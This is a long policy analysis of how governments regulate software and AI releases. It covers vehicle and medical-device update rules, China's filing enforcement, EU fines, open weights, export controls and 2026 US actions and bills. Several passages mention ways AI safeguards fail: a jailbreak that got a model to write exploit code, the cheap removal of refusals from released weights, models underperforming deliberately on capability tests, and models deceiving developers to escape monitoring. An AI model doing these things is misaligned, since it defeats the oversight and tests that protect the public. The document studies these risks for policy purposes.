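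A carmaker can follow a sound procedure for updating software and still release an update that doesn't work well. In December 2023 Tesla sent software to about two million cars in the United States to make its driver-assistance system check more strictly that drivers were paying attention. Four months later, after cars that had received the update crashed, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. The United States does not apply Regulation 156, but an audit of how Tesla distributes software would not have settled whether this change worked.

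Official approval of an update doesn't guarantee that the update is lawful either. After the Volkswagen scandal, Germany's vehicle authority approved new software for the affected diesels that ran one of the main emissions controls fully only between 15 and 33°C, although the average temperature in Germany is around 10°C. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that such software is unlawful if it weakens the controls for most of the year in normal driving, and a German court overturned an approval in 2023.

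These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. No public study seems to compare faulty updates before and after Regulation 156 took effect, and the audits are confidential.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, the FDA can approve some updates before the company has written them. Under a 2022 law, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

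Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and to support another brand of scanner. The plan would specify where the new scans come from, require the test scans to be kept separate from the training scans, and set a minimum score for each group of patients. The company could then send hospitals any version that meets every minimum, with a notice explaining what changed. To make the software look for tumours as well, the company would have to apply again.

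A fixed minimum also prevents gradual decline that a maker might miss, because every version has to pass the same test. The FDA sees the rules for future versions in detail, but it may not see the versions themselves unless it inspects the company's records.

Japan has had a similar procedure since 2020, and Canada also accepts such plans. The AI Act similarly exempts changes that the maker planned in the original assessment, including changes to systems that keep learning in use.

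In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second program raises the alarm sooner for patients the first rated as high-risk. The maker of the first program then retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the second program may raise the alarm too late for some patients, even though it hasn't changed. Both makers have followed their plans, but neither plan covers using the two programs together.

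Plans of this kind are still fairly new, and regulators publish little about what happens under them. The FDA releases summaries of the devices it clears, but no running list of the updates companies make under their plans. This makes it hard to tell whether the plans make devices safer or mainly save companies time and money.

### Models that gain new abilities

A general-purpose AI model can become more capable through further training, new tools or more computation while it works on an answer. The medical approach is probably the best one to adapt to all three, but only if the plan limited what the model can do as well as which changes the developer may make.

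The EU's test works less well because it compares a product with its original assessment, and, as Schnurr points out, general-purpose systems have usually never had one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 used about a twentieth of the computation that went into V3.

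The EU's voluntary code for developers comes closer to a solution. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to update their risk report if a model's abilities change materially, whether through training, tools or computation. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. Whether abilities have changed materially is the right test for an update, but developers apply it themselves.

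A medical plan requires software to remain at least as accurate as the regulator specifies. An AI developer's plan for further training could instead limit dangerous abilities. For example, it might let the developer release new versions freely as long as none could complete more than a certain share of simulated cyberattacks. Any version that exceeded the limit would have to wait for a full review. If one version in six did so, a developer that produced 22 models a year would need about four full reviews annually, which a single team could manage. The limit would fail if a model deliberately underperformed in the tests.

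New tools can matter just as much, even though the model itself stays the same. A chatbot that can explain how to break into a network becomes more dangerous once it can also run programs and send messages. Regulation 156 is a useful precedent because it requires car makers to check how an update affects connected systems. But a car maker knows which systems are in the car, whereas an AI developer's customers can connect a model to tools the developer has never heard of. A plan could cover the tools the developer supplies. For the rest, the regulator would need something like the EU's rule that a company that substantially modifies a system becomes responsible for it.

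More computation at the time of use is the easiest change to overlook, because it need not alter any file, filing or version number. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of its attempts. If a user can pay for 50 independent attempts and can easily tell which of them worked, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

A regulator that had tested the model with one attempt per task would have badly underestimated its abilities. The plan would therefore have to specify how much computation the testers used, and require a new assessment before the developer offered customers more than that. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could enforce such a limit on each account, though a user might open several accounts.

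## Enforcement, foreign suppliers and open release

A developer can secretly break a promise to limit its model's computation, and a developer that never applied for approval won't have made one. Regulators cannot watch every software company, so they rely on intermediaries such as app stores and web hosts, and punish offenders with removals and fines. This works fairly well against a domestic company that sells an app, but much less well against a foreign website, a model that anyone can download, or a model that its developer uses only in-house.

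### Checkpoints on the way to the user

In August 2023, two weeks before China's measures on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers they lacked the required permits. App stores make good checkpoints because they are few and already review apps before listing them. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese stores as "deputised to verify compliance".

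The stores' checks have improved only gradually. Huawei added a specific check for AI filings during a government campaign in 2026, according to the CAC's July report on the campaign. That was almost three years after the measures took effect, so some unfiled services had probably been listed by then. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo now also retest some of the apps they already list, according to the CAC's September report. This can catch developers who list a simple dictionary and later turn it into a chatbot.

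A chatbot can reach users through a website, without an app store. Chinese hosting companies must refuse a site that lacks the ordinary website filing, but that filing doesn't show whether the site's chatbot has been through the AI procedure. Network providers can block a site nationwide, but users can often get round the block with a virtual private network, which sends their traffic through another country.

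Importers are a traditional checkpoint for physical goods. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, before an importer sells a foreign maker's product, it must make sure that the maker has completed the conformity assessment. This suits physical products such as routers, but if a customer downloads a program directly from a foreign maker's website, there may be no importer to check this.

A government can cut off an unlicensed seller's income by forbidding banks to process payments to it. Since 2010, Norway has done this to gambling companies that lack a Norwegian licence. The method does nothing about free software, and a determined seller can disguise its payments or take cryptocurrency.

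Professional buyers are easier to supervise than the public because many already have a regulator. In China, draft guidelines call for banks and insurers to file their use of outside AI models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Government agencies could also refuse to buy uncleared software. But the CAC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written for those agencies, do not specify how to choose a model. They mainly encourage local governments to use the same systems as higher levels of government.

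### China: quick removals and small fines

The CAC launched a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications on 30 April 2026. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists failure to complete the large-model filing among the campaign's first targets. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The first phase of an earlier campaign had dealt with about 3,500, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*.

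At the end of June, 1,586 services had a large-model filing or a registration, so officials had acted against about nine times as many products as they had cleared. However, the 14,000 products include every kind of violation, such as weak filtering and missing labels on AI-generated content, and a single platform can host thousands of small agents, so the total does not show how many companies had skipped the filing.

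The CAC's case list of September 2026 describes what happened to individual offenders. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. It had not labelled its AI-generated content or carried out the required security assessment, and officials ordered the mini-program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that resold access to several large models, also without an assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem.

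The CAC mentioned no fine in either case, though it reported fines in six of the other eight cases on the list, which concerned hacked websites, leaked data and misuse of personal information. It also withheld the companies' names, sparing them bad publicity that might have deterred others.

The cases from 2025 are similar. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* describes a list from that September, which included a case involving a Zhejiang technology company and the security assessment for deep synthesis. In November the CAC summoned the companies behind a group of apps that lacked AI labels, set deadlines and removed apps from stores, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. In December a district of Chongqing penalised an AI platform whose chat function had produced banned material (MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for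 cybersecurity lapses, illegal content*, 2025). Officials often find several violations at once, so it is hard to tell how they would treat a service whose only fault was a missing filing.

Yin and colleagues, lawyers at Fangda Partners, think an unfiled service is most likely to be removed if it has many users or generates illegal content. Criminal cases have concerned the content itself. The founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, faces prosecution over pornography the app generated.

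The fines for not filing are too small to deter a successful company. If a chatbot would earn 1 million yuan a month and the review takes two to five months, waiting would cost the company 2 to 5 million yuan in revenue. The largest fine under the 2022 algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan, so launching early would be far cheaper even if the company were certain to pay it. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from the threat of removal from app stores and platforms. Removal can also happen within days, because the stores and platforms depend on the government's goodwill for their own business.

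### The EU: incident reports and large fines

The EU relies more on companies to report their own problems. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a router maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. After a severe security incident, such as a break-in at the servers that send out updates, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

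The reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be very useful to attackers, EU rules let a national team delay sharing a report with other countries in some circumstances. The duty to report covers products that were already on sale when it began on 11 September 2026, including many that will never need a conformity assessment under the Act.

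Market surveillance authorities in each member state check products after they go on sale. If an authority finds that a connected camera is dangerously insecure, it can order the maker to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the maker doesn't comply, the authority can ban the camera in its own country and notify the others. If neither the Commission nor another government objects within three months, the rest of the EU must restrict the camera too. For software, withdrawal means removing the download. A recall is harder and usually requires an update that fixes or disables the copies people already have.

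The EU's maximum fines rise with the size of the company, while China's are fixed amounts.

| Law | Breach | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 algorithm rules | Failing to file, if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious | 100,000 yuan |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Security or content failures with especially serious consequences | 10 million yuan |
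| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Selling an insecure product or failing to report | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Using AI in a way the Act prohibits | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million under the Cyber Resilience Act, roughly 200 times the highest Chinese fine in the table. But the Act's provisions on fines apply only from 11 December 2027, so for the first 15 months of the reporting duty, companies cannot be fined under the Act for breaching it. The surveillance authorities were still preparing in June 2026, according to the minutes of the European Commission's expert group.

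The first reports should still be useful, because a maker that reports a flaw to the authorities early can get help and warn its customers. But until the fines begin, the Act does little to deter a maker from hiding a flaw, unless attackers or outside researchers reveal it.

### A provider in another country

Both China and the EU apply their AI rules to foreign companies that serve people there. Under China's 2023 measures, the CAC must have "relevant institutions" take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. The CAC's draft rules on AI companions used similarly broad wording, and Han Kun Law Offices read it as covering services offered from abroad.

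The EU's AI Act requires foreign makers of high-risk systems and most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities' questions. If the developer breaches its duties, the representative must resign and tell the authorities why. This gives officials a local contact, but the representative has no control over the developer's servers, and a company that ignores the Act may never appoint a representative.

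Two cases in Italy show how much enforcement against a foreign company depends on whether the company wants access to the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and reopened it about four weeks later. In January 2025 the same authority questioned the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, which replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop using Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could still reach the website.

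A foreign company can also refuse to serve a country. OpenAI blocks access from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Resellers offered access anyway, and the CAC punished several website operators for providing ChatGPT without authorisation, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. The regulator could punish these resellers because they operated in China. Their customers were using a model that no Chinese official had cleared, and the resellers could read their conversations.

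A company that builds a Chinese product on a foreign AI service can expect a more cautious review. Yin and colleagues explain that the CAC regards such a service as a weak point because it is outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lacks the content controls China requires. Using a Chinese model avoids this problem, so the review favours domestic suppliers, whether or not their models are safer.

### Models that anyone can download

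People in Italy could also download DeepSeek's model weights and run them without using the company's website. Most product laws treat free software leniently, for reasons that predate AI. A volunteer who publishes a useful program can't afford an assessor, and might stop if publishing became a legal risk. When a company builds a product from that program, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible.

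The Cyber Resilience Act follows this reasoning. It covers free software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A non-profit foundation that supports free software for commercial use can count as a "steward", with lighter duties. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, but it cannot be fined. The Commission is also working on a voluntary system for attesting to the security of free software. A company that puts a free component into its router must check the component and take responsibility for the whole product.

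The AI Act also exempts free and open-source software unless it is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model is exempt from the documentation duties if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. This exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

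A model marketed as open may not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with that kind of limit. The largest Llama 3.1 model is also over the threshold for systemic risk, so the safety duties apply to its developer whatever the licence, though its weights can remain free to download.

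China's filing requirement covers services offered to the public, so publishing weights for download does not by itself appear to require a filing. A company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot has to file. The requirement also covers AI that a company supplies to run on the user's own device, and three of the 133 services whose filings the CAC accepted in September and October 2026 ran on phones. But a person who downloads a model and runs it at home is not offering a service. Officials can still act against sites that host files, and during the 2026 campaign they had nine open-source datasets taken down.

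A takedown doesn't affect copies that people already have. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, downloading the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model takes:

(810 × 8) ÷ 1 = 6,480 seconds, or 1.8 hours

The Cyber Resilience Act gives a maker 24 hours to issue its first warning. In that time, one such connection could download the model 13 times. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a criminal would have good reason to keep the old one.

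The refusals a developer trains into a model are also easy to remove once the weights are public. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of them from a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. If a regulator had approved the model partly because it refused dangerous requests, people could soon have run a version that refused far fewer of them.

Open release lets outside researchers examine the weights directly, and it lets small companies and universities use a model without depending on its developer. These benefits justify a broad exemption for most models. The usual argument for the exemption is weaker for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because a person who adapts the model to cause harm won't apply for a CE mark as a manufacturer would. The AI Act is right to withdraw the exemption from the largest models, although it still lets their developers decide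 whether release is safe.

### Models that stay inside the company

Product law generally applies once someone offers a product to someone else. An engineer who writes a tool for colleagues has not placed it on the market, so the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to it. China's generative AI measures likewise exclude research and internal use that doesn't reach the public in China (Han Kun, 2026).

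The AI Act goes somewhat further because it also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A bank that builds its own program to score loan applicants will have the duties of a maker, even if it never sells the program. The Act covers general-purpose models less clearly. Its introduction says its duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

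A developer could therefore use a powerful unreleased model for AI research and argue that most of the Act doesn't apply yet. An official could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product. A developer that plans to release the model has to notify the Commission when the model meets the compute threshold, but one that doesn't plan to release it could argue that it isn't a "provider".

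Leaving internal tools unregulated makes sense for ordinary software, since a faulty spreadsheet mostly harms the company that wrote it. But an AI model with internet access can harm outsiders even if it is not for sale. An employee could misuse it, a thief could copy its weights, or the model could break into another company's computers while carrying out a task.

The usual checks would not detect an unreleased model, because it has no listing, import or customer. A regulator would have to look for the model where it runs, perhaps by requiring data centres to report very large training runs, or learn about it from employees. Both would mean supervising the developer's activities before there was a product to inspect.

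### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technology. The draft would add 40 technologies to a national export list, 23 of them in AI, including ones for large models, agents and computing clusters. It would ban exports of "prohibited" technologies and require a licence to export "restricted" ones.

According to Xinhua's account of the commerce ministry's explanation, China's prohibited exports include AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, while AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities is only restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

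For restricted technology, the ministry distinguishes between letting foreigners use a model and letting them have it:

| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use its model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No export licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No export licence |
| Publishes technology as open source | Automatic licence |
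| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

The controls do not cover technology that is already public, whether through open release or academic papers. The ministry expects an automatic licence to be granted almost as soon as the company reports the export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this approach could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed going further by restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

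The ministry gives preventing misuse as one reason for the controls, but they would do more to keep technology in Chinese hands. A foreign criminal could still try to get malicious code from a restricted model through its website. The developer can monitor that customer and close the account, which it couldn't do if the model ran on the customer's own servers. Open release removes that control, yet it gets an automatic licence. China evidently values the spread of its open models enough to accept some of the risk. How strict the rules are will depend largely on whether officials treat a general-purpose model that can write malicious code as prohibited technology.

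Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, without waiting for the final list. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), applies to sales of technology, licences for use abroad and exports already under way. It also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology, so a takeover can require registration even if the company has never released a product.

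DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Yicai (2026) reported that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange its registration covered both recent models and ones it expected to release. The form has fields for the recipient and destination country, which are simple to fill in for a sale to one customer but awkward for a file that anyone can download.

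The public consultation closed on 15 November. Under the draft, a model would count as public technology once it was openly released, so the ministry could stop its export only before the developer published it.

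## How the United States moved toward approving AI releases

Only ten days after President Donald Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to take a chatbot off the market in the United States and abroad. This was four months before China proposed licences for exporting AI. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to give the government legal power to block a release.

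### From deregulation to early access

Trump's second administration began by removing rules on AI, and in its 2025 action plan it criticized "red tape and onerous regulation". Its attitude changed after April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic gave a small group of users access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the White House then briefly explored having the government review models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, wanted future models to be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before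 release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Trump asked for less than Hassett had suggested. He postponed an order in May, and the version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out this procedure:

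1. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
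4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

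Section 3(c) of the order denies officials authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, therefore describes the scheme as voluntary. It warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

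### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export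 controls on a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company believed the officials were reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's filters. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

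Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same code, including the company's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong. The government may have had information it did not share. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China could reach Mythos through the jailbreak, though only anonymous sources support this.

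Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, The Next Web reports, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which the June order had left up to developers.

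Anthropic's account describes a new filter in the software around the model but no change to the model itself. Officials had therefore stopped and then cleared the same model. A regulator that approved only a model's weights would have had nothing new to examine.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called for AI licensing in 2023, described the change as "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

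In June, House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the Anthropic controls, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo. The administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it. A letter from five Democratic senators, announced on 4 August, asked how officials judge whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

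In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further voluntary accord with the White House. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and a government task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House published the dates on 3 December, leaving the companies four weeks to find an auditor. The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish, so they could meet the auditor requirement just by signing a contract.

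### Voluntary or compulsory?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, argues that the reviews are "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says that the request to OpenAI carried an implied threat because officials had already forced another company to withdraw its best model. OpenAI complied, and the government then decided when the public could use GPT-5.6.

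The institute also worries about favouritism. Officials could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election, without publishing a reason. The institute does not claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy describes how the scheme itself puts pressure on developers to take part. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose who gets early access, which gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

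The administration can point to the wording of its order and note that OpenAI received a request, with no legal penalty for refusing. It can also argue that the Anthropic controls came from a separate body of law, which the government has long applied to technology with military uses. On this view, officials dealt with one urgent security problem and asked for help with another.

This description of the law is largely correct. Nobody has to apply before releasing a model, and OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But companies now know that they could lose access to all their customers within hours if they launch against the government's wishes. For the few developers that officials are watching, waiting for approval is the sensible choice whether or not the law requires it. Two models in one summer are a small sample, though, and a different administration could abandon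 the practice without changing any law.

In China, too, officials made filing a condition of launch before any law did. The table compares the two systems from a developer's point of view.

| | United States, 2026 | China's large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No. The benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished | Partly. A national standard lists the risks and pass marks, but the CAC's own test questions are secret |
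| Deadline | Up to 30 days of early access, but no date by which officials must clear a public launch or lift an export control | No limit on rounds of testing. Reviews usually take two to five months |
| Reasons | Anthropic's letter gave no details | Officials tell the company what to change, but publish no refusals |
| Appeal | The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court, and export control law excludes most ordinary court review | In practice, the company changes its model and tries again |

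A Chinese developer can prepare better than an American one because it knows most of what it has to show. The American decisions were much faster, taking 18 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, but the government was giving two companies its full attention, while the CAC clears dozens of services a month.

Keeping the hacking tests secret stops developers from training their models on them, but this does not explain why the American government also kept the procedure secret. Officials could publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can respond without revealing the tests.

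### What a published standard could contain

After the June directive, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

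By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A technique that let a beginner attack many kinds of system with one prompt would score high on several. The companies have not settled how to combine the scores, and a government would still have to decide what total justifies withdrawing a product. Even so, a published scale would have let Anthropic and the Commerce Department argue about specific scores.

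### The proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires approval for an AI release. Six proposals would give the government some power to block a release. They differ mainly in what would trigger that power and who would hold it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment of a dangerous frontier model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Halt deployment | Revised House bill |
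| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model | A new Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Approve or refuse release | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or public deployment of a frontier model | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | Block release and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Release of a highly capable model judged unsafe | The government, in a form still under discussion in September | Block release | In negotiation, with no published text in September |
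| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend release or use | Circulating among lawmakers in October |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Grant or refuse a permit | House bill |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July with a group that included the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would license independent verifiers to check the largest developers (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). The bill would therefore license the assessors rather than the developers, much as the EU designates notified bodies.

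Developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the government about serious incidents. These include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, far more than any fine under China's algorithm rules.

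Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not joined the new version. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers would have less to check a model against than European assessors do.

#### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the six that would require approval for every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The act also relies on private verifiers to test the models, so a lot would depend on who chooses and pays them.

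Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would cover the unreleased models that product laws mostly miss. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require people to supervise that work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

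The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Google DeepMind could release about 33 models in that time at its recent pace of about 22 a year.

#### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher threshold for blocking a model. A court could suspend one only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that evaluators from a government registry would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about such a threat. The department would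 then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Companies could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

No other department or official could suspend a model. This would probably prevent a repeat of June, when Anthropic had to stop selling Fable 5 because of a letter. On the evidence Anthropic describes, a judge applying this test would have left the model on sale.

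The word "imminent" may make the test too weak. Suppose experts see a 1% chance that a new model will help someone kill 100,000 people within a few years. That is an expected 1,000 deaths, twenty times the number in the draft, but a judge might reasonably find that the harm was not imminent. By the time someone was preparing an attack, the model could have been in use for months.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are considering a different approach, in which the government could block a model and the company could then go to court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. If the government had to win in court before blocking a model, the public would bear the risk while the judge decided, but under this approach the company loses revenue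 during that time, even when officials have made a mistake.

Under the other bills, companies could probably rely on the ordinary right to challenge a federal agency's decision in court, unless Congress excluded it. That right would be more useful if the agency published its criteria, because a judge could check whether officials had followed them.

#### Permits to develop AI

The Ban Superintelligence Act would intervene earliest, by requiring developers to have a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The head of the new department would define "advanced", could change the definition as technology improved, and would have complete access to companies' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez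 and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting the bill. Its adjustable definition would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but would give one official as much freedom to decide who needs permission as the CAC has in China.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

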